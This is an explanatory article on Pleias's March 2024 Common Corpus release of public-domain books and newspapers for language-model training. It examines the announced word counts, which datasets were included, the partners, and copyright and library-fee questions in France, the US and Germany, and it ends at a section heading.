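# The first release of Common Corpus, March 2024: a public-domain text collection for training language models

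## What did Pleias release in March 2024, and why?

Common Corpus was first released as a collection of digitised books and newspapers for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pleias, a French start-up, announced it on 20 March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The company said the collection contained 500 billion words, all in the public domain, or free of copyright. In November 2024, Pleias reused the name for a dataset of about two trillion tokens that also includes government documents, scientific papers, web text and code (Pleias, 2024, *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*). The March collection became OpenCulture.

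### Training data, the public domain and scanned pages

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing. Developers take much of that writing from the web, often through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages dating back to 2008. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), Pleias's paper on the November 2024 version, reports that OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens. The openly documented models of early 2025 used between 14 and 36 trillion.

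A token is the unit of text that a model processes. It is often only part of a word, so a text has more tokens than words. The ratio depends on the language and on the program that splits the text. One of Pleias's later collections, financial documents mostly in English, French and German, contains about 14 billion words or 23 billion tokens, roughly 1.6 tokens per word. Pleias counted Common Corpus in words, while most developers count in tokens, so its 500 billion words can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

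Works enter the public domain when their copyright expires, and anyone may then copy, publish or sell them. In Europe this generally happens 70 years after the author's death. The United States has other rules, so the same newspaper can be in the public domain in one country and protected in another. Casemajor (2025), in *Synthèse de la journée d’étude Communs du numérique et IA*, the record of a workshop held in Québec, qualifies the freedom to reuse public-domain works with the word "theoretically", because library holdings often carry additional rights, for instance in the reproductions.

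Public-domain text appeals to people who build models in the open because they can republish it along with the model. Doing the same with copyrighted text is risky. Many developers trained models on Books3, a large collection of books, before a takedown notice under US copyright law removed it from circulation. Langlais and colleagues list it among several datasets whose sudden removal made earlier experiments impossible to repeat.

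Before a model can train on old books and newspapers, a library has to photograph the pages and optical character recognition (OCR) software has to convert the images into text, which introduces errors. Newspapers are the hardest case, because their columns, headlines and advertisements crowd the page. *American Stories*, a paper on the US newspapers that also went into Common Corpus, explains that software which ignores the layout mixes up the text of articles, captions and advertisements. The software also misreads single words. The masthead of a February 1945 issue of *Franc-Tireur*, a Resistance paper among the French newspapers in the collection, evidently read "a paru clandestinement" ("appeared clandestinely"), and the software produced "A para dandestmement".

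### The claim that Pleias disputed

In *Releasing Common Corpus*, Pleias said the collection aimed to show that, "contrary to what most large AI companies claim", developers can train a language model on a fully open corpus without copyrighted content. The announcement named no company, but the best-known statement of the opposing view came from OpenAI, which had presented it to the British parliament three months earlier.

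During its inquiry into large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked OpenAI for its position on copyrighted works in training data and what options existed for building models without them. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) argued that copyright now covers virtually every kind of human expression, including forum posts and "scraps of software code", so "it would be impossible to train today’s leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The company said that training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment", but would not produce systems that meet the needs of today's citizens. The passage was circulating by 8 January 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog.

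OpenAI's claim was narrower than the version that later circulated. It said that a model trained on old books would neither match the leading models nor be of much use, not that training one was impossible. In the same answer, it maintained that copyright law does not forbid training. *Common Corpus public domain data set released* (2024), a note from Open Future, a European organisation that works on digital commons, similarly described Common Corpus as challenging the belief that a model needs copyrighted material to rival those of the leading companies.

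Pierre-Carl Langlais, who coordinated the project, had reasons beyond this dispute. Langlais, a digital humanities researcher and Wikipedia administrator, founded Pleias with Anastasia Stasenko and Ivan Yamshchikov. In a talk reported in Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024), Langlais argued that a model's capacities come directly from its training text, so choosing that text is a cultural matter as well as a legal one. Developers had treated whatever they found online as free, and some of it was probably pirated. Lawsuits such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft were now pushing AI companies to buy licences from publishers. Langlais saw this as a new danger, since only the richest companies could afford the licences. A free corpus would weaken that advantage. Langlais told Euronews that it could "create an incentive for competition", and that people who share a corpus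 also share an interest in improving it.

Language was another reason for the release. In *Data Commons*, a set of slides for a later talk, Langlais and Stasenko wrote that all languages other than English together made up about 2 per cent of the training text for Llama, Meta's family of models. Europe's national libraries hold a great deal of printed material in those languages, and much of it is old enough to be out of copyright.

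### From the French datasets to the announcement

The project began with two French datasets, one of books and one of newspapers and periodicals, which Langlais published on Hugging Face in January 2024. Together they contained 85 billion words, and he called them probably the largest open corpus in French to date. Benoît de Courson and Benjamin Azoulay had already gathered much of the text from Gallica, the digital library of the French National Library, for Gallicagram, a website they run that charts how often a word occurs in French publications over time. Langlais warned at the time of layout problems and a significant rate of OCR mistakes, and argued that the best way to get the text corrected was to release it.

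American newspapers followed within weeks. The edit history of Pleias' *US-PD-Newspapers* shows that Langlais created the dataset on 6 February and uploaded the files the next day. Stasenko and another colleague first contributed between 18 and 22 March, when they revised the dataset card, the description that accompanies a dataset on Hugging Face. A large part of Common Corpus was therefore in place six weeks before the collection was named.

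The announcement came on 20 March. Willison (2024) linked to it that day as "released today", although Open Future, writing on the same date, had it coming out the day before. It opened with four claims:

1. Common Corpus is the largest public-domain dataset that anyone has released for training language models.
2. It includes 500 billion words from a wide range of cultural heritage projects.
3. It covers many languages, and no earlier corpus holds as much text in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Dutch.
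4. It shows that developers can train fully open language models "on sources without copyright concerns".

Anyone with the files can check the claims about size and language. The files alone can't confirm the claim about training, and the announcement named no model trained on the collection. Willison wrote that he was looking forward to trying one. Euronews nonetheless reported that a French start-up had "proved" OpenAI wrong. Pleias also described the text, without giving measurements, as more diverse than the web archives developers commonly use and as ideal for models that handle long documents.

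The wording of *Releasing Common Corpus* (Langlais, 2024) changed after publication. In the part of the post that a French documentation service copied on 22 March, Langlais promises to do without copyrighted content "from Common Crawl and other more dubious sources". The current text stops at "copyright content". The earlier ending was more pointed because it named Common Crawl, on which most of the industry relies.

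Pleias said the release was only the first part of what it had collected, because checking how long copyright lasts on each work took time. It said more datasets would follow in the coming weeks and months, including some from open government data and open science.

### A collection of separate datasets

In March 2024, Pleias released Common Corpus as a Hugging Face "collection", a page of links to separate datasets, each with its own owner and dataset card. By early 2025, Pleias had renamed the page *OpenCulture* and added to it. It then listed 22 datasets, 17 of which belonged to the company.

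Three of the others came from Sebastian Majstorovic, a digital historian credited in the announcement with large collections of books. One consisted of more than 650,000 English books scanned by the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in the United States. Majstorovic described the books in *US Public Domain Books (English)* as "presumed" to be in the public domain in the US. The Internet Archive objected to the dataset, and the dataset's page now has only the metadata and documentation.

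The remaining two belong to BigLAM, an initiative for libraries, archives and museums from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project. One holds newspapers from Europeana, the European Union's portal for digitised heritage. The upload history of BigLAM's *europeana_newspapers* (2022) goes back to November 2022, so in this case Pleias only linked to text that had been public for more than a year.

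The datasets also differ in make-up. For the American newspapers, Langlais converted 2,618 bulk files from Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's online newspaper collection, and kept the Library's division into files. The French dataset includes each issue's title, OCR quality score and, where known, author. *US Public Domain Newspapers*, Langlais's card for the American set, lists correcting OCR errors and removing page headers as future work. It also notes that *American Stories*, a cleaned version of the same newspapers that keeps about a fifth of the material, may better suit readers who care about text quality. The card also answers Willison's question about the "21 millions digitized newspapers" in the announcement. They are editions, meaning single issues, not articles or titles.

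Anyone who wanted to train a model on Common Corpus had to download its parts one by one, convert them to a common format and decide how much damaged text to tolerate.

### Partners and state support

Pleias called Common Corpus an international initiative and named several other organisations as involved. Some of them have documented contributions. Nomic AI, an American company that makes tools for exploring large datasets, drew an interactive map of the US newspapers. Scaleway, a French cloud provider, stored and processed the text. Langlais gives OpenLLM France, a project that develops openly documented models for French, equal credit for storing and processing the US newspapers. OpenLLM France also helped compile the French newspapers. Hugging Face hosted the whole collection. One of its staff, the librarian Daniel van Strien, also maintains the page for the Europeana newspapers, but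 that dataset predates Common Corpus.

There is much less evidence of what three other groups contributed: Occiglot, a research collective for European language models; EleutherAI, a non-profit known for its open models and datasets; and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. On the dataset card for the American newspapers, Langlais thanks all three for "insights and cooperation" but doesn't mention any data, computing power or staff. The announcement lists Occiglot and EleutherAI as associated organisations and leaves out the Allen Institute. Euronews and Open Future repeated the list of partners, which made the collaboration look broader, but they added no detail about who did what.

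The French state's role is better documented, though also vague. Pleias acknowledged the support of LANGU:IA, a "state start-up", meaning a small team inside the French administration that develops a digital service. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the directorate in charge of the state's digital services, backed LANGU:IA, whose aims included easier access to French-language text for training models. The ministry's own motive was the small French share of the data that AI systems use, which it put at 0.2 per cent and called derisory.

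Langlais and colleagues later wrote that LANGU:IA's support "made possible" the creation of the OpenCulture datasets, but they did not specify whether that support was money, staff or access to collections. The Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* describes the project as partly funded by the French government, though Pleias's own acknowledgements give no sum.

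The release is also linked to the European Union through LANGU:IA, the French component of the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), a consortium of member states that pool language data and money for European models. The European Commission set up the consortium under French coordination on 7 February 2024, six weeks before Common Corpus came out, but welcomed its launch only in March 2025. According to the dataset card for the American newspapers, the work was part of the "prefiguration", or trial run, of the services that ALT-EDIC would offer. The public support on record came from France, although Langlais and Stasenko later called Common Corpus "an EU initiative".

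## How much text did it contain, and was it the largest of its kind?

Pleias announced that Common Corpus contained 500 billion words and was the largest collection of its kind. The word counts published for the separate datasets add up to only about 310 billion, and 61 billion of those were in Internet Archive books whose text had disappeared from Hugging Face a week before the announcement. Even without those books, the collection was larger than any earlier public-domain release for training language models.

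### The parts

The people who built the datasets did most of the counting. Langlais's *French Public Domain Books* gives the total for the books from Gallica. Majstorovic's *Library of Congress Public Domain Books (English)* and *Public Domain Newspapers (German)* give rounded figures. Pleias published counts in *German Public Domain*, *Spanish Public Domain Books* and *Greek Public Domain*. Several datasets have no word count, so the table uses the token counts that Langlais and colleagues published for them in 2025, after further filtering.

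| Part | Origin of the text | Items | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspapers | Chronicling America | nearly 21 million | 98.7 billion |
| French newspapers and periodicals | Gallica | nearly 3 million issues | 69.8 billion |
| French books | Gallica | 289,000 books | 16.4 billion |
| English books (text later withdrawn) | Internet Archive | 653,983 books | about 61 billion |
| English books | Library of Congress | 140,000 books | about 8 billion |
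| German books and periodicals | Internet Archive, European libraries | 260,638 texts | 37.7 billion |
| German newspapers | German Digital Library | 4.3 million issues | 13 billion |
| Spanish books | Biblioteca Digital Hispánica, Internet Archive | 302,640 texts | 13.9 billion |
| Greek books and periodicals | Internet Archive and others | 1,405 titles | 0.16 billion |
| Spanish newspapers | Spanish digital collections | no count | no count; 8.0 billion tokens |
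| Europeana newspapers | 23 European libraries | over 1,000 newspapers | no count; 21 billion tokens |
| Italian books | various libraries | no count | no count; 18.2 billion tokens |
| Polish books and newspapers | various libraries | no count | no count; 5.9 billion tokens |
| Dutch books and periodicals | Delpher and others | about 716,000 | no count; 2.7 billion tokens |

Two of these rows call for caution. BigLAM puts the Europeana newspapers at about 32 billion tokens, about 50% more than the later figure. The Dutch set is missing from the collection's Hugging Face page, although Pleias listed Dutch among the languages in which it held the record.

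Hugging Face also displays a row count beside many datasets, but it is less reliable than the cards because the site's viewer often reads only the first five gigabytes of a dataset. For the Library of Congress books it shows 16,500 rows, about 12 per cent of the 140,000 books that Majstorovic counted, and five gigabytes is about 11 per cent of the full 47. For Pleias' *German-PD*, the count is higher than the card's, with an estimated 385,000 rows against 260,638 texts. Pleias changed that dataset as late as July 2024, so it may have grown.

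### The French newspapers and books

Langlais called the French material newspapers and periodicals, and the periodicals vary widely. The collection includes national dailies such as *Le Matin* and the Catholic *La Croix*, but also *L'Apiculteur*, the bulletin of a beekeepers' society, and the monthly parish bulletin of Pierry and Moussy, two villages in Champagne. It also includes *L'Abeille impériale*, which carried court news and fashion under Napoleon III, *L'Art à l'école*, which promoted art in schools, and the *Cours authentique* of February 1876, a list of prices from the Paris stock exchange.

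The items vary widely in length as well as subject. The parish bulletin for February 1914 has 2,158 words, and the *La Croix* of 12 September 1902 has 25,388. An item from *L'Apiculteur*, dated October 1858, has 145,154 words, so the library probably scanned a bound volume as one item. The whole set averages about 23,000 words per issue, while the French books average 57,000.

The word counts may include strings that are not words. For the later dataset, Langlais and colleagues count anything between two spaces as a word. If Langlais used the same method in January 2024, every share price in the *Cours authentique* counts as a word, and a word that the OCR software broke into three pieces counts as three.

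### Do the totals add up?

In the announcement, Pleias gave word counts for only three languages: 180 billion for English, 110 billion for French and 30 billion for German. These account for 320 billion of the 500 billion total, and Pleias did not break down the remaining 180 billion.

English comes closest to its announced figure, but only if the withdrawn Internet Archive books are included. Together with the US newspapers, they contain 160 billion words. Adding the Library of Congress books would give 168 billion, but Majstorovic explains that the Internet Archive set already included them, so this would count them twice. Without the Internet Archive books, the English total drops to about 107 billion words. That total also includes 600,000 German and 400,000 Spanish items that Langlais counted among the US newspapers, which would contain nearly 5 billion words if they were of average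 length.

Pleias' collection page dates the last change to the Internet Archive dataset to 13 March 2024, so its text was no longer available when Common Corpus was announced on 20 March. Without it, the known English datasets total less than 180 billion words. Pleias added a great deal of English later. The history of its *English-PD* (2024) includes an upload on 17 June, and the set eventually reached 174 billion tokens, but someone downloading Common Corpus in March would not have found those files.

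The two main French sets contain 86 billion of the 110 billion French words. The remaining 24 billion could have come from French titles in the Europeana newspapers or from a third set, French-PD-diverse, which held 69.6 billion tokens by 2025. Neither has a French word count from March 2024, so the source of the remaining words is unclear.

The German total, by contrast, is higher than the 30 billion words announced. *German Public Domain* alone contains 37.7 billion, and the German newspapers bring the total to nearly 51 billion. Pleias may have written the announcement before it finished counting.

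The cards account for little of the 180 billion words that the announcement did not assign to a language. The Spanish books contain 14 billion words, though that may overstate the March figure, since the history of Pleias' *Spanish-PD-Books* shows that Langlais was still uploading files in June. Converting the later token counts for the other languages at 1.6 tokens per word, and counting all of Europeana, brings the total to roughly 65 billion words and leaves some 115 billion unaccounted for. The later counts can also greatly overstate what was in the March release. Greek, for example, grew from 157 million words to 4.2 billion tokens.

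Languages other than English, French and German could hardly have supplied the 180 billion words that Pleias would have needed from them in March, from books and newspapers alone. Langlais and colleagues list the fifty largest languages in their 2025 count of the whole November 2024 version, which includes government, scientific and web text. Without English, French and German, the other 47 total about 108 billion words.

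Pleias said that the release was only part of what it had collected, so the headline figure may have included text it had not yet published. The heritage part of the November 2024 version holds 550 billion words by the 2025 count, which exceeds that figure. Part of that total came from English-PD and from sets that never appeared on the original collection's page, such as New Zealand newspapers and Latin books.

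### Twenty-one million pages

Langlais's card counts the 21 million items in the US part as editions. They are almost certainly pages.

The first clue is their length. 98.7 billion words divided by 21 million is about 4,700 words each, a fifth of the average French issue. A big American daily should not be so much shorter than *La Croix*, but 4,700 words is plausible for one crowded page. According to Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released*, a 2026 release of old Massachusetts newspapers has over 16 billion tokens from about 1.5 million scans, or some 11,000 tokens per scan.

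The Library of Congress counts Chronicling America in pages. The collection passed 15 million pages in May 2019, according to Yarasavage (2019), a digital projects specialist at the Library. *Chronicling America Updates 2023 Retrospective*, a yearly survey by the genealogy site The Ancestor Hunt, reports over 21 million pages after the additions of 2023. That is almost the same as Langlais's figure of "nearly 21 million" as of January 2024.

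The number of issues is much smaller, almost 3 million according to *Chronicling America*, a library guide dated February 2024. The guide also gives over 24 million pages, which is too high for that date, since the later *Library of Congress Unveils Major Upgrades to Chronicling America Website* gives more than 23 million. Someone probably updated the guide without changing its date, but an error of that size would not turn 3 million issues into 21 million. At seven pages an issue, the US newspapers would average about 33,000 words per issue, much closer to the French ones.

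The items counted cannot be articles, as Willison had suggested they were, because *American Stories* extracted 438 million article texts from about 20 million scans of the same collection.

The mistake does not affect the word count, which came from the files. But it makes the American holdings seem about seven times their actual size when compared with the 3 million French issues.

### Words and tokens

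Pleias announced the size of Common Corpus as 500 billion words, though people often repeat it as 500 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb for modern English is 1.3 tokens per word, which would give 650 billion tokens. The ratio is about 1.6 in Pleias's financial documents and in the heritage part of the November 2024 version, which is much closer in kind to the March release. That ratio would give 800 billion tokens.

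The ratio also differs between parts of the collection. Dividing the token counts of Langlais and colleagues by the early word counts gives about 1.35 tokens per word for the Internet Archive books, 1.6 for the French newspapers and 2.0 for the American ones. These figures are rough because Pleias filtered the text between the two counts, and because Langlais and colleagues elsewhere in the same paper give Chronicling America 150 billion tokens instead of 199 billion. Damaged text probably explains part of the difference, since a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has to break unfamiliar strings of letters into more pieces.

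If the headline figure of 500 billion meant tokens, the collection would contain between 310 and 385 billion words. The lower figure is close to the total from the dataset cards. The 320 billion words that Pleias itemised by language would also make about 512 billion tokens, at 1.6 tokens per word. One guess is that somebody at Pleias added up tokens and wrote "words", but the announcement gives both the total and the figure for each language in words.

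### Was it the largest?

The main claim was that Common Corpus was the largest public-domain dataset released for training language models. The closest comparison was the Open License Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues put at 228 billion tokens. It mixes public-domain text with program code under free licences, so only part of it is directly comparable.

Common Corpus passes even a strict version of the test, which leaves out the Internet Archive books, every dataset without a word count and every dataset that Pleias changed after March 2024. The remaining datasets are the US newspapers, the two main French sets, the Library of Congress books and the German newspapers, which together contain 206 billion words. That is 268 billion tokens at the lower ratio and 330 billion at the higher one, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

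*American Stories* was much smaller than Common Corpus. It draws on the same newspapers but keeps only a fifth of the material. If that is also a fifth of the words, it contains about 20 billion words.

HathiTrust, a shared digital library of mostly American research libraries, had far more public-domain text than Common Corpus. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Derived datasets* lists 17.1 million volumes with 2.9 trillion tokens, and about 6.6 million of those volumes are in the public domain or under Creative Commons licences. If these are of average length, they hold about 1.1 trillion tokens. The center's tokens are closer to whole words than a language model's are, so the open part of HathiTrust was probably about twice the size that Pleias claimed for Common Corpus. But nobody could freely download its full text in bulk, so the word "released" is an important limit on Pleias's claim.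 The center releases statistics for each page, such as how often each word occurs, and a model can't learn to write from those.

The claims about single languages are weaker. Pleias called its 180 billion words of English "the largest English-speaking dataset to date", without limiting the claim to the public domain. Dolma, an open, mostly English corpus that was already public, has three trillion tokens, more than ten times as much text. The claim makes sense only for text that is out of copyright.

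The claim also looks right for German, with the same restriction. *The German Commons* (2025) describes the openly licensed German corpora as scattered and much smaller than those taken from the web. The claim can't be tested for Dutch because the collection page lists no Dutch set. Some sets did not need much text to be the largest of their kind. Pleias called its 157 million Greek words the biggest open Greek corpus as of March 2024, and at least some of that text is by ancient authors such as Lucian and Ptolemy, in old scholarly editions.

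### Larger collections since

Pleias itself released a larger collection eight months later. The table compares the March release with the main collections of public-domain or openly licensed text that followed.

| Collection | Released | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, as announced | March 2024 | 650 to 800 billion | books and newspapers |
| Common Corpus, strict count | March 2024 | 268 to 330 billion | books and newspapers |
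| November 2024 version | November 2024 | 2,003 billion | heritage, government, code, science, web |
| KL3M | 2025 | 1,200 billion | mostly US government documents |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 1,000 billion | mixed English sources |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | June 2025 | 242 billion | books from Harvard Library |
| German Commons | October 2025 | 154 billion | mixed German sources |

For books, the important newer collection is *Institutional Books 1.0*, which has 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google scanned at Harvard from 2006 onwards. They come from a set of 1.04 million scanned volumes with text, about 394 million pages in total, according to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*. The public-domain volumes hold 242 billion tokens. This is less text than Pleias announced in March 2024, but more than all the book datasets in that release with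 a known word count combined, which total at most about 220 billion tokens, including the Internet Archive books.

Pleias divides the November 2024 version into five parts: 927 billion tokens of books, newspapers and other cultural works, 388 billion of government and legal documents, 335 billion of code, 222 billion of science and 132 billion of web text. In their 2025 paper, Langlais and colleagues reduce the cultural part to 886 billion and add a sixth part for the database Wikidata. Some of the difference arises because they count Wikisource, a library of texts transcribed by volunteers, as web text, whereas Pleias first counted it as culture. They also list 82 billion tokens of US public-domain books. The 61 billion withdrawn words would come to about that many tokens, so the later dataset seems to include the Internet Archive texts again.

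The November 2024 version contains 1.14 trillion tokens of public-domain text, which is about the size of KL3M. An update has since expanded the whole dataset to more than 2.267 trillion tokens, with more text from Asia, Africa and Brazil, according to Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*.

Pleias said the March release contained 500 billion words. The 2025 count for the whole November 2024 version is 1.09 trillion words, a little over twice as many. The increase looks fourfold if the March figure is compared with the later version's two trillion, which counts tokens rather than words. The cultural part of the later version has 550 billion words, only a tenth more than Pleias said it had released in March.

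## Was all of the text free of copyright?

Pleias described all of Common Corpus as public domain. Most of it probably was in the public domain in the country where it was first published, but the broader claims on the dataset cards are wrong. French newspapers from 1929 to 1953 were generally still in copyright in the United States in March 2024. Some of the German and Europeana newspapers look too recent to be in the public domain even under European rules.

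### The rules that the cards applied

For French books, Langlais used the European rule that copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. French law treats newspapers as collective works, whose copyright term runs from publication, so Langlais accepted any French newspaper or periodical more than 70 years old. In March 2024, that meant anything published up to the end of 1953. Signed articles may have a separate term that runs from the writer's death. If so, a 1937 column by a journalist who died in 1960 stays in copyright in France until the end of 2030, although the newspaper as a whole has been out of copyright since 2008.

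Under American law, by contrast, older works keep their copyright for at most 95 years from publication, so everything published up to 1928 was free of copyright by March 2024. Many later newspapers are also free because their publishers did not complete a required step. According to the Clarke Historical Library in Michigan, a newspaper of that period had to print a copyright notice, and its copyright ended after 28 years unless someone requested a renewal. Renewal became automatic for papers published from 1964, which is why the American set stops at 1963. On the set's card, Langlais gave the rule as "any publication without a copyright removal", evidently meaning "renewal".

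The Library of Congress broadly supports this reading. In *Rights and Access*, it says it knows of no copyright restrictions on Chronicling America's newspapers, but warns that those less than 95 years old may contain copyrighted material from third parties. The owner of a syndicated story or comic strip, for instance, could have renewed its copyright separately. According to *Mid-20th century newspapers* (Everybody's Libraries, 2016), relatively few newspapers renewed their copyright in whole issues, but individual contributions are harder to clear.

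Langlais used the Library's files in full and described no search of the renewal records. Such a search would have been difficult. Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* that renewal data is not easily accessible even for books. For American users, the copyright risk therefore lies mostly in scattered items within the later newspapers.

### A Paris newspaper of 1937

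Langlais went further and declared the French sets to be in the public domain "everywhere". The argument depends on the rule of the shorter term, which says that a country protects a foreign work for no longer than the work's home country does. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows countries to apply this rule, and EU law applies it to works from outside the Union, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do most US authors still only enjoy a copyright term of life* (2014) explains. If every country applied the rule, a French newspaper that was out of copyright in France would be out of copyright everywhere.

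The United States does not apply the rule. It gives foreign works the full American term, even if they had lost their American copyright because, for example, a French publisher printed no copyright notice or failed to renew. The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994 restored protection to many such works in 1996. *Highlights of Copyright Amendments Contained in the URAA*, from the U.S. Copyright Office, lists the conditions for restoration, including that the work was first published abroad, was not published in the United States within the next 30 days, and was still within its copyright term at home. For French works, that term must not have expired by 1 January 1996.

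The French set includes the 24 February 1937 issue of *Le Matin*. As a collective work, it stayed in copyright in France for 70 years, until the end of 2007, so it was still protected there on 1 January 1996. Unless the issue was also published in the United States within 30 days, its American copyright revived that day and will last for 95 years from publication, until the end of 2032. When Pleias announced Common Corpus, the issue had been out of copyright in France for 16 years, but its American copyright, if it revived, had almost nine years left.

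The same calculation applies to other French newspapers from 1929 to 1953. The February 1945 issue of *Franc-Tireur* stays in American copyright until the end of 2040. It also applies to books. The Copyright Office gives the example of a French short story from 1935, whose restored copyright expires on 31 December 2030. That date would be the same even if the author had died in 1940.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the copyright restoration in *Golan v. Holder*. It explained that Congress had given works protected abroad "the same full term of protection available to U. S. works".

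Copyrights in American newspapers were not revived in this way. Ginsburg (2010), a law professor at Columbia University, explains that the Berne Convention forbids a country to impose formalities on foreign works but lets it impose them on its own. A Chicago newspaper published on the same day as the *Le Matin* issue would have been out of copyright since the mid-1960s if its publisher did not renew the copyright.

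Few owners are likely to sue over an old newspaper. *Le Matin* closed in 1944, and there may be nobody left to enforce its rights. *La Croix*, however, still belongs to the Bayard group, and owners of restored copyrights can enforce them against a new user without giving notice first. Langlais also wrote that anyone could republish the text without restriction, which goes further than a right to train models on it. Under American law, his statement was wrong for this part of the French material.

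The claim about the American newspapers is also too broad. Langlais wrote that they were free of copyright in every country with a Berne-style system of authors' rights. The shorter-term rule supports this in most of Europe, but Germany has had a copyright treaty with the United States since 1892 that contains no such rule. The Wikipedia article *Rule of the shorter term* describes a ruling that a work in the American public domain was still in copyright in Germany because of that treaty. An article by an American journalist who died in 1970 could therefore be protected in Germany until the end of 2040.

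Two other sets may include text that is still in copyright in Europe. Langlais and colleagues date the German newspapers from 1794 to 1957 and the Europeana newspapers from 1618 to 1990. A 70-year rule would have excluded anything published after 1953. Some of the late dates may be cataloguing mistakes, and some publishers may have given permission. But a newspaper's presence in a library's online collection doesn't prove that it is free of copyright. EU law lets heritage institutions share works online for non-commercial purposes if the works are no longer on sale, as Tarkowski and colleagues point out, but a company training a commercial model can't rely on that permission.

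### The French National Library's fee

The French National Library (BnF) restricts the use of its scans even where copyright has expired. The terms Langlais quotes require a licence and a fee for commercial reuse, defined as reselling the content in a processed product or a service, or any other reuse that directly generates revenue. They don't mention training, but selling access to a model trained on Gallica's text might count as commercial reuse.

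In reply, Langlais cited Article 14 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Under that article, when the copyright in "a work of visual art" has expired, a copy of the work, such as a photograph of an old painting, gets no new copyright unless the copy is itself original. The article doesn't cover most of what Pleias collected, because texts such as novels and newspaper articles are not works of visual art.

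The French culture ministry had already given a better argument. In *Question N° 23878* (2013), Isabelle Attard, a member of the National Assembly, asked on what legal basis the library claimed to own digital copies of public-domain works. The ministry replied that the library had no intellectual property rights in them, because a scan is a copy without originality. That reasoning applies to text as well as pictures.

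But the ministry defended the fee on other grounds, arguing that the library owned the files as physical property because it had made the scans with its own money and staff. It said the library could charge under a law of 17 July 1978 that lets public bodies ask for payment when others reuse their information. Article 14 deals with copyright and related rights, so even if it covered text, it would not obviously remove a fee of this kind.

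BnF still requires authorisation and payment for commercial uses of images and sound recordings, "whether in the public domain or not", according to its page *Order a reproduction with a commercial use*. Academic publications are exempt, but databases that sell large digital corpora are not. The page mainly concerns pictures and sound, although any type of reproduction may be involved. BnF's licence terms (2023) also set a fee for documents that a customer will resell as part of a product or service. BnF's *Guide juridique IA* (2026), a legal guide that covers the training of AI models, has a chapter on heritage data protected by contract.

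Pleias gave the files away, so the fee matters more to companies that build paid products from them. A company that downloaded the text from Hugging Face may never have agreed to Gallica's terms, and it is unclear whether the library could make the company pay. The American newspapers don't have this problem, since the Library of Congress claims no additional rights.

### The Internet Archive books

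The only public dispute on record concerned English books. Majstorovic had selected 653,983 of them from the Internet Archive in three ways:

1. Some came in bulk from collections whose descriptions promised only public-domain material, such as Cornell University's.
2. Others came from a search of the whole Archive for items whose "possible copyright status" was "not in copyright".
3. Every item also needed a record in Open Library, the Archive's book catalogue, to keep out texts that were not books.

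The third step has no bearing on copyright, and the second is only as reliable as whoever filled in the field.

Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, objected in *Please use materials from the Internet Archive, but not this way*, a comment on the dataset's page. He wrote that uploaders had supplied the metadata and that nobody should rely on it to decide whether a book was free of copyright. Majstorovic had also posted the dataset without consulting the Archive. Kahle urged Hugging Face to remove it and warned researchers against using it.

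Kahle's main concern was legal risk. Authors and publishers were already suing over AI training on books, and a mistake could expose Hugging Face, the Archive, the uploader and anyone who downloaded the files to legal action. Kahle gave two precedents. The Authors Guild had sued HathiTrust over a plan to open up "orphan works", books whose rights holders nobody can find. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free e-books, had faced years of litigation in Germany over material that was in the public domain in the United States but not there. Kahle added that copying the books in bulk could harm the Archive's relations with its partners, and invited researchers to get in touch about large requests.

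The dataset's defenders replied in the same thread. One wrote that matching with Open Library had greatly improved the metadata and that, as far as they could check, the collection complied with American law. They said it was probably among the safest datasets available for pre-training, so deleting it over copyright would be "deeply ironic". Another user, cointegrated, asked the Archive to suggest a better way to build a set of books that would be safe to use worldwide. Without a better way, they expected people to keep using this dataset.

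Kahle did not name any book in the dataset that was still in copyright. The roughly one hundred records displayed in Majstorovic's *US PD Books* all date from 1922 or earlier, so those books are free of copyright in the United States regardless of what an uploader wrote about them. If the rest are similar, the defenders were largely right about American law. Removing everything published after 1928 would have addressed much of Kahle's objection, provided the publication years were correct.

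It would not have made the books safe to use worldwide. One of the displayed records is for *War and Love*, a 1919 book by the English poet Richard Aldington, who died in 1962. The book remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2032. Another record, for John Rodker's *Poems* of 1914, gives the year of Rodker's birth but not of his death. Anyone applying the European rule would have to find the missing date, and Tarkowski and colleagues note that such dates are often hard to obtain.

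Majstorovic removed the full texts pending a more reliable way to select the books. The latest change in the file history of Majstorovic's repository, storytracer's *US-PD-Books*, is to the page with the removal notice. According to the date on Pleias' collection page, the texts were gone a week before the announcement of Common Corpus.

A participant in the thread replied to cointegrated that they would release "a very large collection of open datasets in the next few days", and that this plan was "also motivated by the present discussion". The participant was probably Langlais, since the description and timing fit Common Corpus. If so, the dispute helped prompt the release, or at least influenced its timing. Pleias nevertheless kept the emptied dataset in its collection.

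Majstorovic soon restored a small part of the material, the Library of Congress books, which make up about a fifth of the original books and an eighth of the words. Majstorovic could cite the Library's own statement that these books "are in the public domain and are free to use and reuse". Others later relied on the same statement when they took 135,500 books from the collection for the *Library of Congress* part of Common Pile.

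Majstorovic seems to have kept looking for a better method. The Hugging Face profile includes a May 2024 list of 225,000 records. Its title suggests that it matches books HathiTrust considers public domain in the United States with copies in the Internet Archive. Using it would mean relying on a library's judgement instead of the uploader's claim, but for about a third as many books.

### Pleias's later checks

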